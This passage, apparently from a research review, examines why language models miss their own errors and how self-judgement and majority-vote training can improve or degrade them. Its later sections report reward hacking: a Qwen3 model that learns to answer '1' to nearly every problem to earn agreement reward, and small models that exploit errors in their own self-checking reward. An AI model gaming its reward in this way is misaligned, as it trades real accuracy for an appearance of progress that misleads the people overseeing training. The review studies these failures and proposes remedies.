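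*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems. Six models answered medical questions about images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh conversation that did not reveal which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the model had written it itself. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

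The judge saw no label and had no memory of an earlier conversation, so neither can explain this result. When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. We would expect both results if the same gaps affected how the models answer and how they judge.

Missing knowledge explains only part of this weakness. Jin and colleagues also tested cases where a model had accepted an answer but reached a different one when it solved the question again. The model turned the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, then answered that question without seeing either candidate answer. This procedure withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. So for some errors, the model could obtain the deciding evidence but had not based its first verdict on it, perhaps because it made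 too little use of the image.

Using a different kind of judge does not guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster judges, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study defines an error as a departure from human raters' scores, so unstated conventions among the raters may explain some of the shared errors.

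The practical benefit of a second model is also uncertain. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted five errors in each of 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. The experiment is also a poor test of gaps in Claude's knowledge, because the errors were not Claude's own.

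### The same error in a different turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses these marks to test whether a model treats an error in its own turn differently from the same error in the user's turn. In one version of each test, the model's turn already contains a wrong answer, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains the question and the same wrong answer, and the model replies.

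In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The model stopped without correcting the 3 when it was in the model's own turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when the 3 was in the user's message. The full set has 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 GSM8K problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 mathematics problems with real errors made by language models.

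Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's turn}}$$

A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its rate of right answers falls when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. If the rate falls from 55.6% to 36.3%, the blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models that do not produce long reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. A model that corrects an error in the user's turn has the knowledge to correct it, so missing knowledge can't explain its failure on the same error in its own turn.

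Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table shows how often models then reached the right answer after an error in their own turn, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model without long reasoning | No addition | "Wait" added | Corresponding reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
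| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples. In five common collections of model answers, the median answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the median trace in one collection of reasoning traces contains 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, even though over 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical subjects. The model therefore seems to have learned a general habit of correction rather than mathematics.

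Tsui also directly shifted the activations of two small models from the pattern for text in the model's turn towards the pattern for text in the user's turn. The models then corrected themselves more often, while a random shift of the same size generally had no such effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, and the effect is much weaker for real ones. When Tsui moved errors that models had made and left uncorrected into the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the turn therefore helps only a little, at best, with these errors. The remaining failures may reflect shared gaps in knowledge.

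Moving an error from the model's turn to a user's message changes more than its apparent author, because a model can naturally stop after a complete answer of its own but is expected to reply to a user. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. The models also were not asked to review anything, so the experiment better explains why they fail to correct themselves unprompted than why they misjudge answers when asked. Every item contained an error, so the experiment can't show how many correct answers a model would abandon after "Wait".

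If the earlier conversation made models lenient, their reviews should improve in a fresh one. Song tested this using the F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh conversation and 27.1% in the original one, but the difference was not significant. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the reviewer in the fresh conversation also lacked the original request, and Song's records of these reviews do not include Claude's raw output.

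### Favouring one's own output

A judge that scores its own answers above those of other models may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Self-preference is* the part of the difference that quality does not justify. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures it by subtracting a reference judgement of quality from the judge's score for its own answer. If the judge and the reference both give the judge's answers 8 out of 10, the measured bias is zero, even if the judge gives other models' answers only 6.

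A model's mistake in judging a hard question can look like bias toward its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a 2026 paper on self-preference tests, therefore adds a comparison with a model of similar ability. If a judge picks its own wrong answer over a better one in 40% of cases, and the other model's wrong answer in 35%, only 5 percentage points are self-preference. The other 35 reflect poor judgement of hard questions.

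Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having models judge selections instead of generated text. When the source of each selection was hidden, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after controls for quality and the judges' severity. When labels were added, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of their actual source.

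Hiding who wrote an answer may not prevent self-preference when a judge can recognise its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this bias with a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour their own output. A preference for text that judges find predictable explains little of the bias in code and perhaps most of it in health answers. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a programming benchmark but only 1.03 on a health benchmark. On the programming benchmark, the ratio reached 1.88 for outputs that judges identified as their own.

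These results suggest that favouritism has two separate sources, a label naming the author and features of the text itself. A review prompt that refers to "your previous answer" supplies the label. A tester can measure the label's effect by showing the model the same answers twice, once as its own and once as another model's, and comparing the share of wrong answers it identifies each time.

Self-preference would also matter when a model has to choose between its own draft and a human colleague's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of employees, so a model that favoured its own drafts on such tasks could pass over better human work.

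If a model chose its own draft over a better human one, it might not be favoring its own work in particular. It might prefer any machine-written text, or fail to recognize what makes the human draft better. Having the model also rate an equally good draft from another model would help separate these explanations. If it rated that draft as highly as its own, self-preference would not be the cause.

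A model can appear satisfied with its own work when it has simply misjudged it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from Epoch's previous round in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had evidence of the flaw but misread the cause, which can happen without any preference for its own work.

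### Detecting, locating and repairing errors

Recognizing that an answer is wrong doesn't improve it unless the model can also find and fix the error. Li measured how often three models flagged and repaired their own wrong answers. Li also asked each model to locate its error, then gave that location back as a hint. In another test, the models had up to three rounds to check their answers and solve the problem again.

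| Model | Errors | Flagged | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint | Repaired within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

GPT-3.5 flagged eight times as large a share of errors as Claude 3 Haiku but repaired slightly less, which suggests that detection is not the main obstacle to repair. The hints also made both models worse. Li's paper states that hints hurt all three models, but its figures show DeepSeek's repairs rising from five to eight.

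Tyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that telling models the true location of an error helped them correct it. The results probably differ because Li's models often named the wrong step and then changed a correct part of the solution. This is a guess, since Li did not check the locations against human labels. It could be tested by giving the same model both its own error locations and the correct ones for the same errors.

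DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three models, at 94%, but repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips that a second look can fix. There are too few errors to establish that DeepSeek is worse at repairing them, let alone Li's explanation for it. If DeepSeek's true repair rate were 27.8%, the combined rate of the other two models, it would still repair five or fewer of 30 errors about 12% of the time.

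The evidence for the explanation is even weaker. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, but the models classified their own errors, and their ability to do that is among those in doubt. DeepSeek's percentages also can't be based on all 30 errors, because six errors would be 20% and seven would be 23%. Its three shares of 44%, 33% and 22% would fit four, three and two errors out of nine.

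To test this properly, people would need to sort several hundred of a strong model's errors by type. If strong and weak models corrected the same share of arithmetic slips and the same share of misreadings, the mix of error types would explain the difference in their overall correction rates. If the strong model still corrected a smaller share within each type, Li's categories would not explain the difference.

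The test included only answers that were initially wrong, so each extra round gave the models another chance to find the right answer without risking a correct one. Repeated solving could therefore produce the weaker models' much better three-round results without any self-evaluation.

Another way to isolate repair is to tell the model the correct answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, did this with eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic and logic questions:

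1. The model answers a question, and the researchers keep the question if the answer is wrong.
2. The model sees its reasoning, its wrong answer and the correct answer, and writes a hint that must not reveal the correct answer.
3. The model tries the question again with only the hint to help.

Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average. For a model that starts at 60%, that gain amounts to correcting 11% of its errors. The models didn't have to detect their errors, since they were told that their answers were wrong and given the right ones. Many of their hints were vague or illogical, and some of the mathematics models made up additional problem text. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains.

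Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when given the correct answer would also fail without it. Their test doesn't quite support this, because writing a hint that conceals the answer is a different skill from correcting a solution. The model also had to start again without its earlier reasoning. On the other hand, some of the 4.4-point gain may come simply from trying again, since a new sample can be right by chance. A second attempt with no hint would show how much the hints contributed. The result applies only to small models.

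### Pressure from the review prompt

The causes so far mostly explain why models leave errors uncorrected. Models also abandon correct answers, and asking them to find problems may lead them to do this, because a model trained to follow instructions can comply by reporting a problem whether or not there is one.

Pressure of this kind makes a model flag more answers without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model in the earlier break-even example is right on 800 of 1,000 questions. Under a neutral prompt, it flags 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and review raises accuracy by 0.8 points. If a leading prompt raises those shares to 80% and 40%, while the chances of repairing or spoiling a flagged answer stay at 0.4 and 0.5, review repairs 64 answers and spoils 160, lowering accuracy by 9.6 points. The leading prompt would still look better in a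 test that used only wrong answers, because recall on those answers improves.

In Li's test, Claude 3 Haiku changed at least 28 answers when told to correct any errors, even though it had not flagged them when asked whether they were correct. These changes all helped because every answer in the test was wrong, but the same readiness to change answers could make correct ones wrong.

Repeating the request may add to the pressure to report errors. Song describes an earlier experiment where a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% without finding more of the real errors. Song attributes this to the model amplifying its own mistaken confidence. Alternatively, a model that must report something may report false problems once it runs out of real ones. The evidence is weak, since Song does not rely on the earlier study's conclusions.

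Leading wording in the prompt can't be the only reason models change correct answers to wrong ones when asked to review them. The neutral prompts that Huang and colleagues tried also made Llama 2 much less accurate on CommonSenseQA. Any request for a review may suggest that something is wrong, or the model may answer less accurately the second time. Asking the original question again, without mentioning a review, would distinguish between these explanations.

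The effect of pressure also seems to depend on whether the model has a reliable check. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when prompted to replace faulty answers, kept all of its right answers on SAT puzzles but changed almost every first clue in Codenames. When a model's own approval serves as the feedback, it can even change too few answers. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which the model used each verdict and its explanation to guide the next answer. Across their five sets of medical questions, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

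### Telling the causes apart

A tester can distinguish the causes by changing the judge, the turn, the label, the help available or the prompt, one at a time, on the same saved answers. Except in tests of locating or repairing errors, these must include both right and wrong answers to show whether the model has become more accurate or only more critical.

| Proposed cause | Symptom it predicts | Test that shows it |
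|---|---|---|
| Shared gaps in knowledge | The model accepts its own errors more often than other models' errors, and repeats them when it solves the question again | Have several models judge one another's answers with the author hidden, and adjust for each judge's leniency and each author's errors, as Jin and colleagues did |
| Conversational role | The model corrects an error in the user's turn but leaves the same error in its own | Move the same answer between turns, as Tsui did, and repeat with "Wait" added |
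| Self-preference | The model gives its own output higher scores than its quality justifies | Compare it with equally good output from a similar model, with no labels, true labels and swapped labels |
| Weak locating or repair | The model flags a wrong answer but revises the wrong step or makes a new error | Supply the true location of the error, then the correct answer, and compare each result with a plain second attempt |
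| Pressure from the prompt | The model flags or changes more right answers as well as more wrong ones | Compare neutral and leading prompts, and include a control that only repeats the question |

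## Using a model's own judgements to improve it

A judge that misses many errors can still help to train a model, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The usual procedure needs a set of questions but no answer key:

1. The model writes many answers to each question.
2. The same model scores each answer.
3. The developers keep the answers with high scores, or give them more weight than the rest.
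4. They train the model on those answers, and may then repeat the steps with the trained model.

Training can raise accuracy in ways that don't depend on the model's judgement, so comparing accuracy before and after this procedure doesn't show how much that judgement contributed. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the effect of the third step alone, which they called the *generation-verification gap*.

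### The generation-verification gap

Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $\hat u(x,y)$ be the score it gives that answer as a judge. A function $w$ turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case the weight is 1 above a cut-off and 0 below it, which amounts to filtering. The reweighted model is

$$f_w(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u(x,y))$$

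If $J_x$ is accuracy on question $x$ and $J$ is the average over all questions, then

$$\mathrm{gap} = J(f_w) - J(f), \qquad \mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}} = \mathrm{mean}_x\left[\frac{J_x(f_w) - J_x(f)}{1 - J_x(f)}\right]$$

The relative gap expresses the gain as a share of the room for improvement.

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on every question, and when judging its own answers it accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 40 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 50% to 72.7% (40/55). The table compares this with a model that is 90% accurate and has the same acceptance rates.

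| | 50% accurate model | 90% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 100 answers | 40 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 answers | 15 | 3 |
| Accuracy after filtering | 72.7% | 96% |
| Gap | 22.7 points | 6 points |
| Relative gap | 45.5% | 60% |

The more accurate model has the smaller gap, as with the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measured. Its relative gap is larger even though the judge is no better, so neither number measures the judge alone. If the judge accepted 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, it would keep 30 right and 30 wrong answers from the first model, and accuracy would stay at 50%. A judge that accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones lowers accuracy.

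Song and colleagues name three conditions for improvement. First, the answers to a question must vary in quality. If a model always gets half of the questions right and the other half wrong, filtering can't help it, because the answers to any one question are all right or all wrong. Second, the judgements must be informative, which the gap measures. Third, the trained model must reproduce the reweighted answers faithfully. If its accuracy is at most 3 points below theirs, a gap of 22.7 points guarantees an improvement of at least 19.7 points.

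Training can also raise accuracy by more than the gap. After one round on GSM8K, Qwen-1.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored higher than their own filtered answers had, because they had learned to put the final answer in the required format. Comparing accuracy only before and after training would have made this extra gain look like a result of the models' judgement.

### Which models and tasks show a gap

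Song and colleagues tested base models, which have learned only to predict text, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each one. One check used the probability the model gave to the label "Correct", much like P(True). In other checks, the model reasoned about an answer before scoring it, or compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

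On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all of these checks, although they solved some of the problems. Larger models typically gained a few points. For Qwen-2 72B, three checks used separately gave gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gain of 3.65 points. The checks often disagreed about which answers were good, so combining them could catch errors that a single check missed.

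When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Better judging may not explain the whole rise, since the relative gap also grows when a model becomes more accurate and its judging stays the same. A second experiment is more convincing on this point. The gap grew when larger models judged a fixed set of answers, but shrank when larger models wrote the answers for a fixed judge, because the errors were harder to detect.

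Later work also finds that small models struggle, but results differ on how large a model must be to improve. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model often made correct solutions wrong when it revised them using its own feedback. A 4-billion-parameter model got better at logic puzzles with two or three characters but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. The paper also notes that other researchers have obtained gains at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains models with pairwise comparisons on tasks without an answer key, the trained model's win rate against the original rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion.

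How well a model can improve using its own judgements depends as much on the task as on the model's size. Song and colleagues gave the Qwen-2 models 288 Sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid and factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Model | Facts: accuracy | Facts: gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 13.87% | +0.04 points | 0.62% | +0.04 points |
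| Qwen-2 7B | 29.09% | +0.79 | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.45% | +0.28 | 8.82% | +16.99 |

Filtering almost tripled the largest model's accuracy on Sudoku but did not improve the smaller models' accuracy. A Sudoku grid is easy to check in principle, but the model still has to be able to do the checking. On factual questions, even the largest model gained almost nothing from filtering. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact or did not, and that checking its answer adds no knowledge.

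Repeating the procedure brought little further improvement. On GSM8K, the gap of four Qwen-1.5 models fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it fell no more slowly in the larger models than in the smaller ones. The models' answers also became less varied, as measured by pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$.

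Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it can answer correctly in many attempts. For example, before training, a model might answer one question correctly in 60% of samples and another in 10%. If it always gets the first right and the second wrong after training, its average accuracy rises from 35% to 50%. But with 50 samples per question, it would almost certainly have found both right answers before training, and now it can find only one.

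### Recognising facts and recalling them

The models that Song and colleagues tested date from before 2025, and newer evidence complicates their result on facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them repeatedly during training. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce the answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they quickly lost the ability to recall the earlier ones, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

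The researchers then replaced some of the answers with new ones. When asked, the models gave the new answers, but they judged both the new and the old ones correct. Nothing in their training had indicated that the old answers were now false. Such a model's judgements would not help to filter out outdated facts.

OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed a similar difference on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. But it accepted the correct score in 80% of cases and rejected a false one in 88%. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only those it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

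That is unlikely, because the researchers supplied the false scores. A model's own wrong answer is one it already found plausible, and Song and colleagues measured near-zero gaps on such answers. So a model may well recognise a fact it cannot recall and still approve its own wrong answer. Davidson and colleagues did not test self-improvement. A direct test would show GPT 5.4 wrong scores it had produced and count how many it accepts.

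### Sharpening

A model can improve by using its own judgements even though the procedure adds no new information. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this by a difference in computational difficulty. Finding the complete answer to which a model gives the highest probability can be intractable, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model can therefore rate a good answer highly but rarely produce it.

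They call training that moves a model towards the answers it rates most highly *sharpening*. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its probability, $r = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. When training maximises this reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{r/\beta} = \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each probability is squared and then rescaled so that the total is 1. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a repeated version, in which the newly trained model supplies the rewards for the next round. If a question has three possible answers, ideal training changes their probabilities as follows:

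| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After one round | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| After two rounds | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| After three rounds | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Training improves the model on this question if A is right and makes it worse if B or C is. In the table, the model has almost no other answers left to choose from by the third round, which may explain why the gap disappears after a few rounds and why variety declines.

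Whether sharpening raises a model's accuracy depends on how often the answers it rates highest are right. Huang, Block and colleagues had seven models choose the most probable of 50 samples on six tasks. This often beat greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at every step. According to their theory, fine-tuning on selected samples works only if the model already gives good answers enough probability for them to appear among the samples. Reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it explores unlikely answers.

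A model's verdicts on its own answers can favour the right answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of samples and the same wrong answer in the other 70%. Rewarding answers according to their probability strengthens the wrong answer. But a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would keep 24 right and 21 wrong answers out of 100, so most of the accepted answers would be right.

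### Verdicts as rewards

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B answer users' requests and grade its own answers. They trained it to prefer the answers with higher grades, and repeated this three times. The model got better at both following instructions and grading. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares answers, it beat an early version of GPT-4. However, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics.

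*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model as both writer and judge. The model compares its answers to a request in pairs, and answers that win more comparisons earn more reward. A second reward trains the model to judge consistently. This training raised Qwen3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 52.37% to 59.90%. However, consistency is only a rough substitute for accuracy, because a judge that always prefers the more formal answer is consistent even when that answer is worse.

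Pang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, start from the claim that evaluating text is easier for models than writing it. To support this, they asked three models to write sentences using given words, then asked each model whether its sentences used those words. People also judged the sentences.

| Model | Acceptable sentences | Correct verdicts | Best result from a fixed verdict |
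|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, 780 million parameters | 27% | 42% | 73% (always "no") |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | 39% | 54% | 61% (always "no") |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 60% | 66% | 60% (always "yes") |

The percentage of correct verdicts was higher than the percentage of acceptable sentences, but the two smaller models would have given more correct verdicts by rejecting every sentence. They may still have accepted a larger share of the good sentences than of the bad ones, which is all that training requires, but these figures can't show whether they did.

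The training results are better evidence. The model answered reasoning questions and received a reward of 1 whenever a frozen copy of the original model judged its answer correct. Freezing the judge kept it from becoming more lenient during training. For the smallest of the three models, average accuracy on 12 tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%, compared with 43.9% when the reward was based on the true answers. But majority voting over 40 samples reached 35.5% without any training, so sampling alone could have provided most of the gain. The trained model has the advantage of needing only one sample per question.

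### Majority answers as rewards

A model can also generate rewards without judging anything. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most frequent answer as correct. Answers that matched it earned 1 and the others 0, and GRPO did the rest. The researchers trained on the questions of each benchmark, without the answers, and then tested on the same questions. Accuracy changed as follows:

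| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were large on the three mathematics benchmarks and small on GPQA's science questions. Trained models could beat the original model's majority vote, although that vote had supplied the first labels. Zuo and colleagues point out that the labels improve during training, because the model's majority answers get better as the model does.

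Some of the gain probably doesn't come from learning which answers are right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. Its accuracy on AIME and AMC problems still went up. They think sharpening can help on other problems, where the model's majority answer is right. Learning the expected answer format, which inflated the results of Song and colleagues' trained models, could also contribute.

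### How a shared error takes over

Rewarding the majority answer is harmful when most samples contain the same error. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of samples and gives the same wrong answer in the other 70%. In a GRPO group of ten samples with this split, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.65 and each right one gets −1.53. Training therefore makes the right answer rarer and increases the wrong answer's majority in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Using a judge that shares the error to filter samples has the same effect. If it accepted 80% of these wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, filtering would cut the share of right answers from 30% to 14%.

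Training a model on its own judgements can make it much less accurate. In an experiment from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the average reward of a Qwen3 model rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The model had learned to answer "1" to nearly every problem, a form of reward hacking. All of its samples then agreed, which earned the full reward for agreement, but "1" was correct for only about 2.4% of the problems. Someone who tracked only the reward would have seen steady progress.

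He, Zuo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on agreement or confidence. They tuned the training settings for each reward, but nearly all runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewards for low average uncertainty per token produced repetitive text.

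In another experiment, the model trained on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. This supports the sharpening theory, though the evidence comes from a single small model.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests more directly whether wrong labels cause the collapse. During training with majority labels, label accuracy fell before performance did. When the researchers used an answer key to remove the wrong labels, training stayed stable.

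### Why more problems can make it worse

He, Zuo and colleagues found that larger training sets made training less stable, although more data usually makes it more robust. They trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with up to 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking.

Sharpening each problem separately can't explain this, or why a model would give the same answer to every problem. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) proposes that the problems influence one another through shared parameters. In Ding's mathematical model, each problem has two possible answers. The preference between them depends on a parameter specific to the problem and on one common to all problems, which could represent a bias towards a certain number or format.

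Training pulls in two directions. Each problem gradually settles on its own majority answer. Meanwhile, any accidental lean in the shared parameter shifts the votes on all problems, and the shifted votes strengthen the lean. With $N$ problems, each specific parameter receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, but the shared one collects the signal from every problem. A larger set therefore slows the settling and gives the lean more time to grow. In simulations with three samples per vote, collapse set in above roughly

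$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F)}, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence, $p$ is the initial probability of each problem's preferred answer, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the maximum of $F$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p = 0.62$, the limit is about 490 problems. With $p = 0.75$ it is about 10,000, and above $p = 0.79$ the simplified model never collapses. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ for a real language model, so the formula can explain why a limit exists but can't predict its value.

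Ding also trained a small neural network with majority rewards. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, though the theory's predictions from the network's initial state underestimated how often the network would collapse.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority-vote rewards can replace true rewards, and looks for a component that the reward errors in a batch share. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions can partly cancel out, while errors that all favour the answer "1" add up.

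### Proposed remedies

The easiest precaution is to train briefly on a small set. He, Zuo and colleagues got stable gains from training on the 40 problems in one competition benchmark. On larger sets, a developer has to stop training before the collapse. Because the reward keeps rising throughout, the developer needs some problems with known answers to see when accuracy starts to fall.

Other remedies change the training signal. *Don't Peek at the Answer* blocks that signal on the tokens of the final answer, so that the reward can't directly make "1" more probable, and accuracy stayed close to that of training with true answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward on the distribution of all the answers, because a simple vote discards every answer except the winner. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window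 in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors individual problems to catch when the right answer is disappearing.

Ding tested a bonus for variety among the answers in a batch. The bonus stopped the network from drifting towards a single answer, but a different shared drift took over and accuracy still suffered, since variety alone doesn't show which answers are right.

Information from outside the vote makes it easier to overturn a popular wrong answer. *When Self-Belief Misleads* proposes obtaining true labels for some problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to answers that an outside tool has checked. Both methods partly abandon the original aim of having the model improve by its own judgement alone.

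*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that self-improvement is strongest where the checking is most reliable. It ranks formal proof checkers highest and a model's unaided self-assessment lowest. The survey also describes Self-Verified Distillation, which filters a model's solutions using only the model's own verdicts and still improves results in mathematics, science and coding.

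Self-assessment works better when the model can check its answer against the question, as it could with the SAT puzzles. He, Zuo and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The reward was the model's own judgement of whether its expression reached the target. Around step 200, these judgements became less accurate as the model began to exploit errors in them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

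## Training a model to revise its own answers

If the training questions have an answer key, a developer can check which revisions succeeded and train the model on those instead of on its own judgements. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model to imitate recorded corrections.

### Why imitation falls short

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate examples of correction on MATH, using two methods. In the first, based on a method called STaR, the model answered many problems and reviewed its answers. The researchers kept the exchanges in which it corrected a wrong answer, trained the model on them, and did this three times. In the second, Pair-SFT, they built artificial exchanges by joining one of the model's wrong answers to a right answer to the same problem. They also ran each method with extra examples in which the first and second answers were both right, to teach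 the model when to leave an answer alone.

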